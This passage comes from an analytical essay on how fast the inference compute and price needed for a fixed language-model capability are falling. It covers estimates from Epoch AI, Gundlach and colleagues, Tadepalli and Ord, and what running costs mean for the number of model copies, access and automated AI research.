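| 110 | 65 | 1.4 | about equal |
| 200 | 1,950 | 1.7 | large, by 24 times |

The large model uses eight times as much compute as the small one to get the same answer on short lists, but the small model uses 24 times as much as the large one on long lists. The result in the last row depends heavily on the small model's success rate. If that rate stayed at even 1% on long lists, the two models would use about the same amount of compute.

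FLOP per token is therefore a good guide to which of two models is more capable if one developer trained both with the same recipe at about the same time, and runs them with the same software and reasoning effort. For a single model, generating more tokens usually improves answers until the gains level off. When models come from different companies or were released several months apart, a severalfold difference in FLOP per token or in the number of tokens is too small to show which is better. A brain and a model don't meet the conditions for comparison by FLOP, and nobody has measured how the brain's gains from extra time compare with those of models.

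## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen

Software improves so quickly that comparing two models by FLOP can be misleading if they were released several months apart. The broadest estimate so far is that the inference compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the tenfold saving in Erdil's GPT-4 example would take about two and a half years. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 for the annual factor. Prices have fallen faster, partly for reasons unrelated to the amount of arithmetic.

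### Working back from prices

In principle, a researcher can measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen by picking a set of tasks and a target score, then finding the model that reached the score with the least arithmetic at each date. The researcher counts 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes, plus the arithmetic for attention. Plotting the lowest count at each date on a logarithmic scale gives a curve whose slope is the yearly rate.

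Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' active parameters, so outsiders can't do this count for the most capable models. The companies do publish a price per token. Researchers therefore start from the price of a task, which is the product of three factors:

$$\text{price} = \text{FLOP} \times \text{cost per FLOP} \times \text{markup}$$

Suppose that in one year the FLOP needed for a task fall by a factor of 3, the cost per FLOP falls by a factor of 1.4, and competition cuts the markup by a factor of 1.2. The price falls by a factor of about 5, and a customer can't tell how much of that came from needing less arithmetic. Software can also lower the cost per FLOP without reducing the number of FLOP, for example by storing parameters in 4 bits or serving larger batches.

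### Models that anyone can sell

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these factors. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 out of archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests, which gives the cost of running a whole test and therefore includes the extra tokens of models that reason at length. Then they fitted

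$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where *t* is the date and the logit is the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score.

The main fit excluded any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but that estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% range runs from a 1.5-fold annual rise in cost to a 32-fold annual fall.

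The team repeated the fit with only open-weight models to remove the effect of changes in the markup. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and sell access to it, so a provider that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. The lowest price should therefore stay close to the cost of running the model. For these models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics.

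The team then divided by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware, which left 3.2 and 3.3. The claim that software makes inference about three times more efficient each year comes from these figures. Dividing by 1.43 assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year. But according to the title of the Epoch AI page the team cites for this figure, performance per dollar improves by about 30%, which would be a 23% fall in cost. With that smaller correction, the figure for science questions would be 3.5.

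The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in the science fit, the hardware-adjusted factor was 0.85, so a given score became slightly more expensive, though the 90% range, 0.43 to 1.7, includes no change. They suggest that many developers care more about speed or other abilities than about the cost of these tests. The filter also makes a fall almost inevitable, because a model that scores no better than an earlier one must be cheaper to enter the sample.

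The threefold figure therefore describes the models that cost least for their capability, not the typical model. That makes it the right figure for judging how little compute is enough, since a single efficient model can show that a task needs less than people thought. The rate of decline still depends on the capability level chosen. Across all models, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

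The estimate also includes savings that don't reduce FLOP. In an earlier draft on LessWrong, Gundlach and colleagues listed lower precision and better scheduling among the improvements included, so FLOP probably fell less than threefold. The draft's estimates ranged from 3 to 12 times a year, depending on the method.

*The Price of Progress* cites one measurement that doesn't use prices, the energy study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The paper describes that study's 3.1-fold gain from better models as similar to the threefold annual rate, but the gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is about 1.8-fold a year.

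### Price declines of up to 900 times a year

Epoch AI had reported much faster declines earlier in 2025. For each of six tests, it set a target equal to a well-known model's score, listed the successive record-low prices among models that matched it, and fitted a line to those prices. Across tests and targets, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Using only data from January 2024 onwards raised the median to 200.

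For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 did better on the science questions for $0.12, a 312-fold drop in price in 21 months. Those two prices imply a 27-fold drop per year. The fitted line, which also accounts for four models in between, drops 40-fold per year.

These figures exceed those of Gundlach and colleagues for several reasons. Epoch AI measured the price per token and left out reasoning models, whose long answers would have made that measure misleading. It used 36 distinct prices, some from the first years of the market, and accepted trends based on as few as four of them. The number of tokens explains only part of the gap. When Epoch AI compared six of its trends with the cost of running the whole test, the largest difference was between a 400-fold yearly fall in the price per token and a 200-fold yearly fall in the cost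 of the test.

Epoch AI has since called this analysis less than ideal evidence, partly because it is unusually vulnerable to developers training their models for the tests. In 2026, Epoch put the fall in cost at "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. In its FrontierMath comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2, cost fell threefold over eight months, which fits that range because it would be a 5-fold fall if continued for a full year. Tokens fell 8.6-fold over the same period, which would be 25-fold over a year. OpenAI set both prices, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the FLOP changed.

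Estimates of how fast prices for programming tasks have fallen depend heavily on the statistical method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year, but the same data give anything from 33-fold to 146-fold, depending on whether the fit treats the dates or the costs as the source of error. On a second coding test with a shorter history, the range is 31-fold to about 3,200-fold.

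At the other extreme, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The models in each tier presumably improved as prices fell, so these figures understate the decline for a fixed capability.

### How much of the fall was arithmetic

Two of the price comparisons involve open-weight models, so the FLOP can be estimated too. GPT-4's figure is unpublished, but Erdil's estimate for leading models of the time, 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token, can be used in its place.

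In Epoch AI's data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4's original score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in July 2024. The price of a model with that score had fallen 375-fold in 16 months, from $37.50 to $0.10 per million tokens. Llama needs 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, 6 to 60 times less than GPT-4 by Erdil's range of estimates. Cheaper chips, more efficient use of them, lower precision and smaller markups must account for the remaining 6- to 60-fold drop in price.

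On WeirdML, matching GPT-4 took a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It reached the same score for $0.0014 per task, while GPT-4 cost about $0.60, or 430 times as much. Llama 3.3 needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and by Erdil's range, GPT-4 used at most seven times as much and possibly less. Unless GPT-4 also wrote far more tokens per task, at least a factor of 60 in the price drop came from something other than doing less arithmetic.

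The apparent savings from software also differ greatly between the two tests. An 8-billion-parameter model was enough on HumanEval, while models smaller and cheaper than the 70-billion-parameter one evidently fell short on WeirdML. Training for the test could explain the difference, since HumanEval's problems date from 2021 and are widely known, while WeirdML's tasks are deliberately unusual. Epoch AI notes that developers seem to have used their knowledge of tests in training more often since 2024. If such training explains the difference, familiar tests exaggerate how much compute software has saved on other tasks.

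### Capability per parameter

For models that use all their parameters for every token, FLOP per token is proportional to size, so researchers can avoid prices by tracking how small a model can be. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{parameters a reference model would need for the same score}}{\text{parameters the model has}}$$

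If a model with 2 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would, its density is 3. To find the equivalent reference size, the team trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a formula that predicts loss from size and amount of training text. They used larger existing models to relate loss to test scores. They could then work back from a model's test score to a loss, and from that loss to the equivalent size.

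Among 29 open models, the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall by a factor of 10.8 each year. For example, the team's own MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

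This is three times the factor that Gundlach and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from extra training. The reference models are all trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, so a small model trained on more text gets a higher density even if nothing else about it is better. With the 2024 constants in the loss formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens predicts text about as well as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. That gives it a density of 2.9, a gain that takes about five months at the reported growth rate.

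Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also varies with the tests and the reference models. They used five well-known tests, including HumanEval. Their reference models are so small that they had to extrapolate far to estimate the equivalent sizes of large models. They also found that models made by pruning or distilling a larger one usually had a lower density than the original. This counts against Byrnes's suggestion that distillation drives most of the fall in inference compute, though the finding covers only distilled models from 2024 and earlier.

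Factual knowledge seems not to follow the trend at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports on how well 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026 recall facts. Ten times the parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a constant size should therefore have gained about 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same paper agrees that density has risen on reasoning tests. So a small model can learn to reason like an older, larger one, but it needs about as many parameters as ever to store what the larger one knows. (In a mixture-of-experts model, most of them can stay inactive.)

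Another check uses memory limits rather than prices. Epoch AI reports in a review of its 2025 findings that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so such a model needs no more than about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The saving within a year could be tenfold or more if leading models need as much as 10¹² FLOP per token, but close to nothing if they need only 10¹¹. The smaller model may also write more tokens to reach the same answer, which would reduce the saving.

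### Years for a tenfold cut

Tadepalli combined four estimates into one rate. The calculation uses log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, because rates in this form can be added and averaged. A 2.5-fold yearly fall is 0.92 log points. Dividing 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, by the rate gives the number of years for a tenfold cut.

Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for open-weight models on science questions, which is 1.17 log points. The other half is split equally between three estimates of training compute:

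- 0.99 for language models from 2012 to 2023
- 0.92 for image-recognition networks
- 0.09 for the software gains in the LSTM and transformer study that work equally well at any scale

The weighted average is 0.92, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02.

| What falls | Estimate | Yearly factor | Log points a year | Years for a tenfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 | 0.42 | 5.5 |
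| Compute | Tadepalli, pooled rate | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Compute | Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models, science questions | 3.2 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| Compute | Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 | 2.02 | 1.1 |
| Parameters | Tsinghua University, 51 open models | 10.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Price | Gundlach and colleagues, all models on the frontier | 5 to 10 | 1.6 to 2.3 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Price | Epoch AI, median | 50 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

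At the pooled rate, a model would match GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a tenth of the inference compute by about September 2025. The 95% range for that date runs from spring 2024 to autumn 2028.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because Tadepalli averaged the uncertainties of the individual estimates and left out the disagreement between them. The lowest of the four estimates, 0.09, is far below the bottom of the range, and at that rate a tenfold cut would take 26 years. That estimate is low because Tadepalli counted only a small part of the gain in that study. Counting the whole gain, including the part that grows with scale, would raise the study's estimate to 0.80 and the pooled rate to 1.04, or 2.8-fold a year. Three of the four estimates also measure training compute, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute for running a model. Tadepalli acknowledges this and included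 them because there is so little direct evidence on inference.

Tadepalli's paper asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. This requires the compute needed to run each automated researcher to fall fast enough. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all five other inputs.

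### Savings bought with extra training

The estimates above also count savings from longer training as software improvements. Epoch AI estimated that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times the training compute. At that rate, a threefold cut would take 3 to 9 times the training compute.

The training compute of leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If developers had used all of that growth to make models smaller, it would have cut inference compute by a factor of 2.1 to 4.5 each year, enough to explain most or all of the threefold gain. They used much of it to make models more capable, so the true share is lower, but nobody has measured it.

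The saving is real for users whatever its source. The source matters for forecasts, because savings that depend on ever larger training budgets will slow down when those budgets stop growing.

### The chess record

Chess programs provide a longer record than language models do. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 100 million or more in 1997.

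That is at least 5,000 times fewer positions in 12 years, or roughly a halving each year. The comparison is rough because the phone's opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, and a program that examines fewer positions may do more arithmetic on each. But Pocket Fritz is good evidence that Deep Blue had far more computing power than grandmaster chess required, as Max H suspected of the brain.

Chess also suggests that these gains depend on growing research effort. Tadepalli cites a 2024 estimate by Erdil and two co-authors that each doubling of total research effort on computer chess produced 0.83 doublings of efficiency, making programs about 1.8 times as efficient. The estimate's range is 0.53 to 1.12 doublings. Tadepalli's own figure for AI is 1.07, but it comes from a period when the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. If the relationship holds and hiring slows,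 the compute needed for a fixed capability will fall more slowly, and the tenfold cuts in the table will take longer.

### Data that would narrow the range

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the resources each model uses along with its score. For closed models, the most useful addition would be the total FLOP used on the test, which a company could disclose without revealing its model's design. For many open-weight models, evaluators can already estimate FLOP by multiplying the number of active parameters, which is public, by the number of tokens used, which Epoch AI records. The resulting series would not depend on markups or hardware prices.

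The tasks would have to be new and private, since the gap between HumanEval and WeirdML suggests that results on familiar tests can be off by a large factor. They should also measure factual recall, reasoning and long agent tasks separately, because a single average would hide that one of these has hardly improved per parameter.

Listing each model's training compute beside its inference compute would show which reductions in inference compute came from using more training compute. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the inference compute and no more training compute, the whole reduction comes from better software or data. If the new model also took nine times the training compute, longer training alone could explain the reduction.

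## Why the cost of running a model today matters even if it falls tenfold

Erdil told Max H that GPT-4's running cost would matter even if later software could match the model with a tenth of the compute. At the pooled rate, that reduction would take about two and a half years. Until then, the current cost limits how many copies of a model anyone can run and which jobs are worth giving it. Users' bills may also never fall, because people often spend the savings on more capable models and harder tasks.

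### How many copies the chips can run

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power is equal to about 20 million H100s, with a combined peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At the 17% of peak that Erdil estimated for generating text, they would deliver 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Suppose a new model needs 10¹² FLOP per token, the top of Erdil's range for leading models, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second.

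| | At release | After a tenfold cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per token | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s for one copy | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Copies on all the world's AI chips | 68 million | 680 million |
| Copies on one company's million H100s | 3.4 million | 34 million |

If the number of copies grew at a steady percentage rate until the cut was complete, the copies would do

$$\frac{10-1}{10\,\ln 10} \approx 39\%$$

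of the work they could have done if the cheaper software had existed from the start. The other 61% is the price of the delay, and the percentage is the same however long the cut takes. The stock of chips would also grow in that time. At 2.5-fold a year, it would be about ten times as large after two and a half years, so the world could run 100 times as many copies as at release.

These numbers assume that the copies are identical and can share each read of the parameters. If each copy had its own parameters, as Byrnes expects of a human-level AI, memory bandwidth would limit how many could run. A copy with 500 billion one-byte parameters that had to read all of them 50 times a second would need 25 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes a second in March 2026. That is enough for 2.8 million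 such copies, compared with 68 million if the copies could share reads.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers the opposite change, an increase in inference compute. If a developer reaches a new level of ability by having the model use 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally able model that didn't need the extra compute. In the example, 68 million copies would become 680,000. Ord notes that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies, each 100 times slower. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Slowed a hundredfold, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

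### Who can afford a new capability

In an example from Epoch AI, an AI can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but doing so costs $50,000 at first. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A customer who values the result at $3,000 would have to wait about 15 months, or 21 months if costs fell fivefold a year. A bank that values the interface at $100,000 could buy it on the first day.

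Ord expects this kind of inequality to grow as models rely more on inference compute. He points out that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. A user can also concentrate the extra compute where it helps, for instance by using 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question. A larger network doesn't allow this because it makes every answer more expensive.

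The first AI systems that can do a person's job may therefore cost more than hiring the person. Ord thinks this would reduce their immediate effect and could give policymakers and safety researchers time to study them before companies use them widely. Cheap systems, by contrast, would be profitable at once, and their owners could spend the profits on chips to run more copies.

High running costs also make a model's parameters less worth stealing, because the thief still has to pay for inference. For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models to have somewhat smaller benefits and risks. High costs offer little protection against someone who needs only a few answers, such as information for making a chemical or biological weapon, because that person can afford to run an expensive model for a short time.

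Extra inference complicates laws that set thresholds in training compute. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. This is consistent with the estimate he takes from Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten times more inference compute has the same effect as using 3 to 10 times more training compute. But he also says that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so a developer may not be able to achieve this.

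Someone who can afford a lot of inference now can also use it to make the next model cheaper to run. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way. The program used a long search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a professional player, and 5,185 with it. Ord thinks companies might do something similar with language models, though he is unsure whether it would work. If it does, companies that can pay for a lot of inference will gain a lead, even while its high cost is a barrier for users.

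### Where the savings go

Developers often use better software to make a more capable model rather than a cheaper one. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed test score had fallen rapidly. They also observed that much of the recent progress on advanced tests was possible only with more costly models. Both can be true because a fixed score gets cheaper to reach while the best score rises beyond what the cheaper models can achieve.

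Posted prices show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 monthly prices from 86 providers with a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores. Following each model's own price gives a fall of only 7% a year, since companies rarely change the price of a model after launch. To hold capability constant instead, Zhu fitted

$$\log(\text{price}) = a + b\,\theta + \delta_t$$

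where *θ* is the model's capability and *δ*ₜ is the effect of the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10 to 59%.

The average price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so buyers got the whole improvement as more capability. The index fell in steps, when new models appeared. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

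A 40% yearly fall is a factor of 1.7, far below the factors of 5 to 10 that Gundlach and colleagues found. They tracked the models that cost least for their score, while Zhu's index weights every listing equally, including those that few people buy. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found a sevenfold yearly fall without weights and a 21-fold fall when models were weighted by use. The main estimate also depends on how the capability scale is built, with different choices giving yearly falls of between 29% and 59%. Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check for contamination showed signs consistent with it.

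Zhu estimated the cost of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The uncertainty ranges all include zero, so we can't tell from them whether the cost fell at constant capability or prices stopped falling. The token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month.

Measuring the cheapest way to do a task gives a very different result. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI announced the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's series can't be used to test this estimate because it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

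Total spending can rise even when each task gets cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The article compares this to coal consumption, which soared after steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, as the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865. But spending would also double if twice as many people did the same tasks at the same cost per task, so the total doesn't show that tasks have become harder or models larger.

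More recent data suggest that some companies are keeping the savings. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the price American businesses pay for a million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents, according to Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The share of usage going to the leading models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month, so part of the lower price probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models. The top 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, though one month doesn't establish a trend.

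### Ord on the cost of an hour's work

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but the headline figures don't include what the models cost to run. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) asks how the hourly cost of AI agents is changing. It defines hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon in hours of human working time.

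Suppose the best agents' horizons triple each year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If the cost of the task grows tenfold, the hourly cost more than triples, and the best agents become like Formula 1 cars, in Ord's comparison: impressive, but too expensive for most people to use.

Ord had reason to suspect that costs were rising. By his figures, the number of parameters in leading models grew 4,000-fold over seven years, and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. For models that use all their parameters for each token, that would mean about 400 million times as much arithmetic per task. Cheaper chips and better software have offset some of the increase, but he didn't know how much.

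Ord couldn't just use METR's total cost for each model's run. METR keeps running a model until the results stop improving, so the total includes a variable amount of computing that made no difference. He instead used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent on a task. At first, spending a little more makes the horizon much longer, but then the curve flattens.

The hourly cost is lowest at the point on the curve where spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%, which Ord calls the sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. He admits that this threshold is arbitrary, but it is closer to the conditions under which METR measures its headline figures.

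| | Cheaper conditions, per hour | Near the limit of the model, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | $40, at the sweet spot | $350, for tasks of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13, for tasks of 45 minutes | $120, for tasks of 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at the sweet spot | $13, where the curve flattens |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. The longest tasks for o3 cost about $525 per attempt, and the model fails at half of them. If a customer can recognise a failure and pays for each retry, a success costs about $1,050 on average.

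Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use of AI agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence is weak in several places. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which a claim about a trend needs. METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on the older o1, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between those models and the rest. Longer horizons are still linked to higher costs, but the comparison of o3's cost with a human's wage may no longer hold.

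### Temporary costs and larger tasks

Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis couldn't show how quickly older capabilities become cheap. Even if the figure of $350 an hour for o3 is right, it would fall to the $120 an hour a human costs in eight months if costs fell fivefold a year, and in less than six months if they fell tenfold.

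This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a particular task will stay expensive. It doesn't refute Ord's claim that practical use will fall further behind. Suppose that the hourly cost of the newest capabilities triples every year, while the cost of any given capability falls fivefold a year. A capability that arrives a year later then starts out three times as expensive, and takes an extra

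$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5} \approx 0.68 \text{ years}$$

to reach the same hourly price. Each year of progress by the best models would take 1.68 years to become affordable. With a tenfold yearly fall it would take 1.48 years, so the gap would still widen. It stops widening only if the hourly cost of new capabilities stops rising.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes that the hourly cost is rising. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, points out that tasks that take people longer naturally take models more tokens. If an old model does a one-hour task for $5 and a new one does a two-hour task for $10, the total cost has doubled, but the cost per hour of human work is still $5. Progress like this could continue without making AI less competitive with people. If the new model instead costs $40 for the two-hour task, the hourly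 cost has risen to $20, and further increases like that would eventually make AI more expensive than a person.

In Redwood's account, a model's cost at first rises in proportion to the length of the task, as a human's does. Beyond some length, each further increase takes a growing multiple of the compute. A better model's cost stays proportional up to longer tasks, so it can do larger tasks at the same fraction of human cost. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to the cost of a human.

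The distinction is useful, and Ord already makes it by dividing by the length of the task when he defines hourly cost. The disagreement is about the measurements. Redwood drew its charts with invented data to illustrate the idea, so they can't show which kind of progress happened. Ord's charts use real data. Even the lowest hourly costs in them vary 100-fold between models, while horizons vary only about 15-fold, but Ord distrusts the prices of the expensive models.

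### What a fixed budget buys

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, consider someone whose budget never grows. They compare the best model this person could train for $1,000 with the models of a company that increases its spending 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and from training methods that improve 2.8-fold. Each model's loss falls with its effective training compute *C* according to

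$$L = 1.7 + 1070\,C^{-0.155}.$$

At the paper's 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the $1,000 model starts with 10²⁰ FLOP. Time is counted from the point when 10²⁰ FLOP is enough to train a leading model.

| Years | Company's advantage in loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 0.20, the maximum |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.01 |

The company pulls ahead at first, but both models approach the same minimum loss of 1.7, so its lead eventually shrinks even though it keeps spending more.

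Someone with a fixed budget for running models catches up with the leading models faster, because a model ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute to train well. *Meek Models* assumes that the size of model a user can run at a given price grows ninefold a year, the slowest price trend in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis. The effective training compute of the best model the user can afford to run would then grow 9² × 2.8 = 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leading models. A user whose model starts with one ten-thousandth of the leading model's effective compute would catch up in 3.3 years. If running costs instead fell by the pooled 2.5-fold a year from software and 1.4-fold from hardware, catching up would take about ten years.

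The team also found that, among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test for language models, has moved much closer to the best score overall. The data are sparse, and the gap may have narrowed partly because the test has a maximum score. The narrowing is consistent with the short lag Epoch AI found between the leading models and open models that run on a consumer graphics card.

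A small difference in loss can still matter a lot. When a task requires several correct answers in a row, the larger model's advantage lasts longer. In a contest such as a cyberattack, the stronger side may win nearly every time despite a narrow lead, because it can look for situations the other side handles badly. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from their own attempts instead of from human text.

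The current cost of running powerful models matters even if, as forecast, everyone eventually has them, because until then only a few organisations can run the best ones. The team calls this period a "governance window". During it, rules can target those organisations and they can develop safety procedures, but they can also gather power.

### Cheaper models as more workers

The number of copies matters most when the copies do research, because they can then help cut the cost further. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that one unit of compute produces on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, raising efficiency is like adding researchers, as is the tenfold cut in the copies example.

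Many economic models treat research effort as a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore requires many different tasks, and more work on some of them can only partly make up for a shortage on others:

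$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma}X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

*R* is total research capacity, *α* is the share of tasks AI can do, *L* is the number of human researchers and *X* is the work of the AI systems, measured in researchers. Tadepalli sets *σ*, which describes how easily work on one task can replace work on another, at 0.61. (The formula applies as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that no humans are needed on the automated tasks.)

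Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers. If running each AI researcher took a tenth of the compute, the same chips could run 100,000.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research capacity before the cut | After the cut | Limit with unlimited AI labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 68,000 | 370,000 |

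When AI can do half the tasks, a tenfold cut in running cost gives the company ten times as many AI workers but raises its research capacity by only about a quarter, because the 1,000 humans limit how fast the other tasks get done. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same cut multiplies capacity by six. Running cost therefore matters more as models become more capable.

Tadepalli finds that progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough in response to research. He estimates that efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the minimum his model requires, while the matching figure for capability is 3.45. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations, and 49% of the simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments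 and for training new models, so a shortage of compute for either could still prevent such an acceleration.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also list slow growth in inference compute among the possible limits on AI research. Their rough calculation is less favourable to acceleration, which would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest the increase is about 9%, though it has been growing.

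### When today's cost misleads

Forecasts that reach several years ahead shouldn't rely on the present cost. Over five years, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 100-fold at the pooled rate, and 8-fold or 24,000-fold at the ends of the 95% range. If some use of AI costs a thousand times too much in 2026, nobody can tell from that alone whether it will still be too expensive in 2031. The present running cost is a much better guide to future cost for hardware that can't run new software, such as a chip with one model built in.

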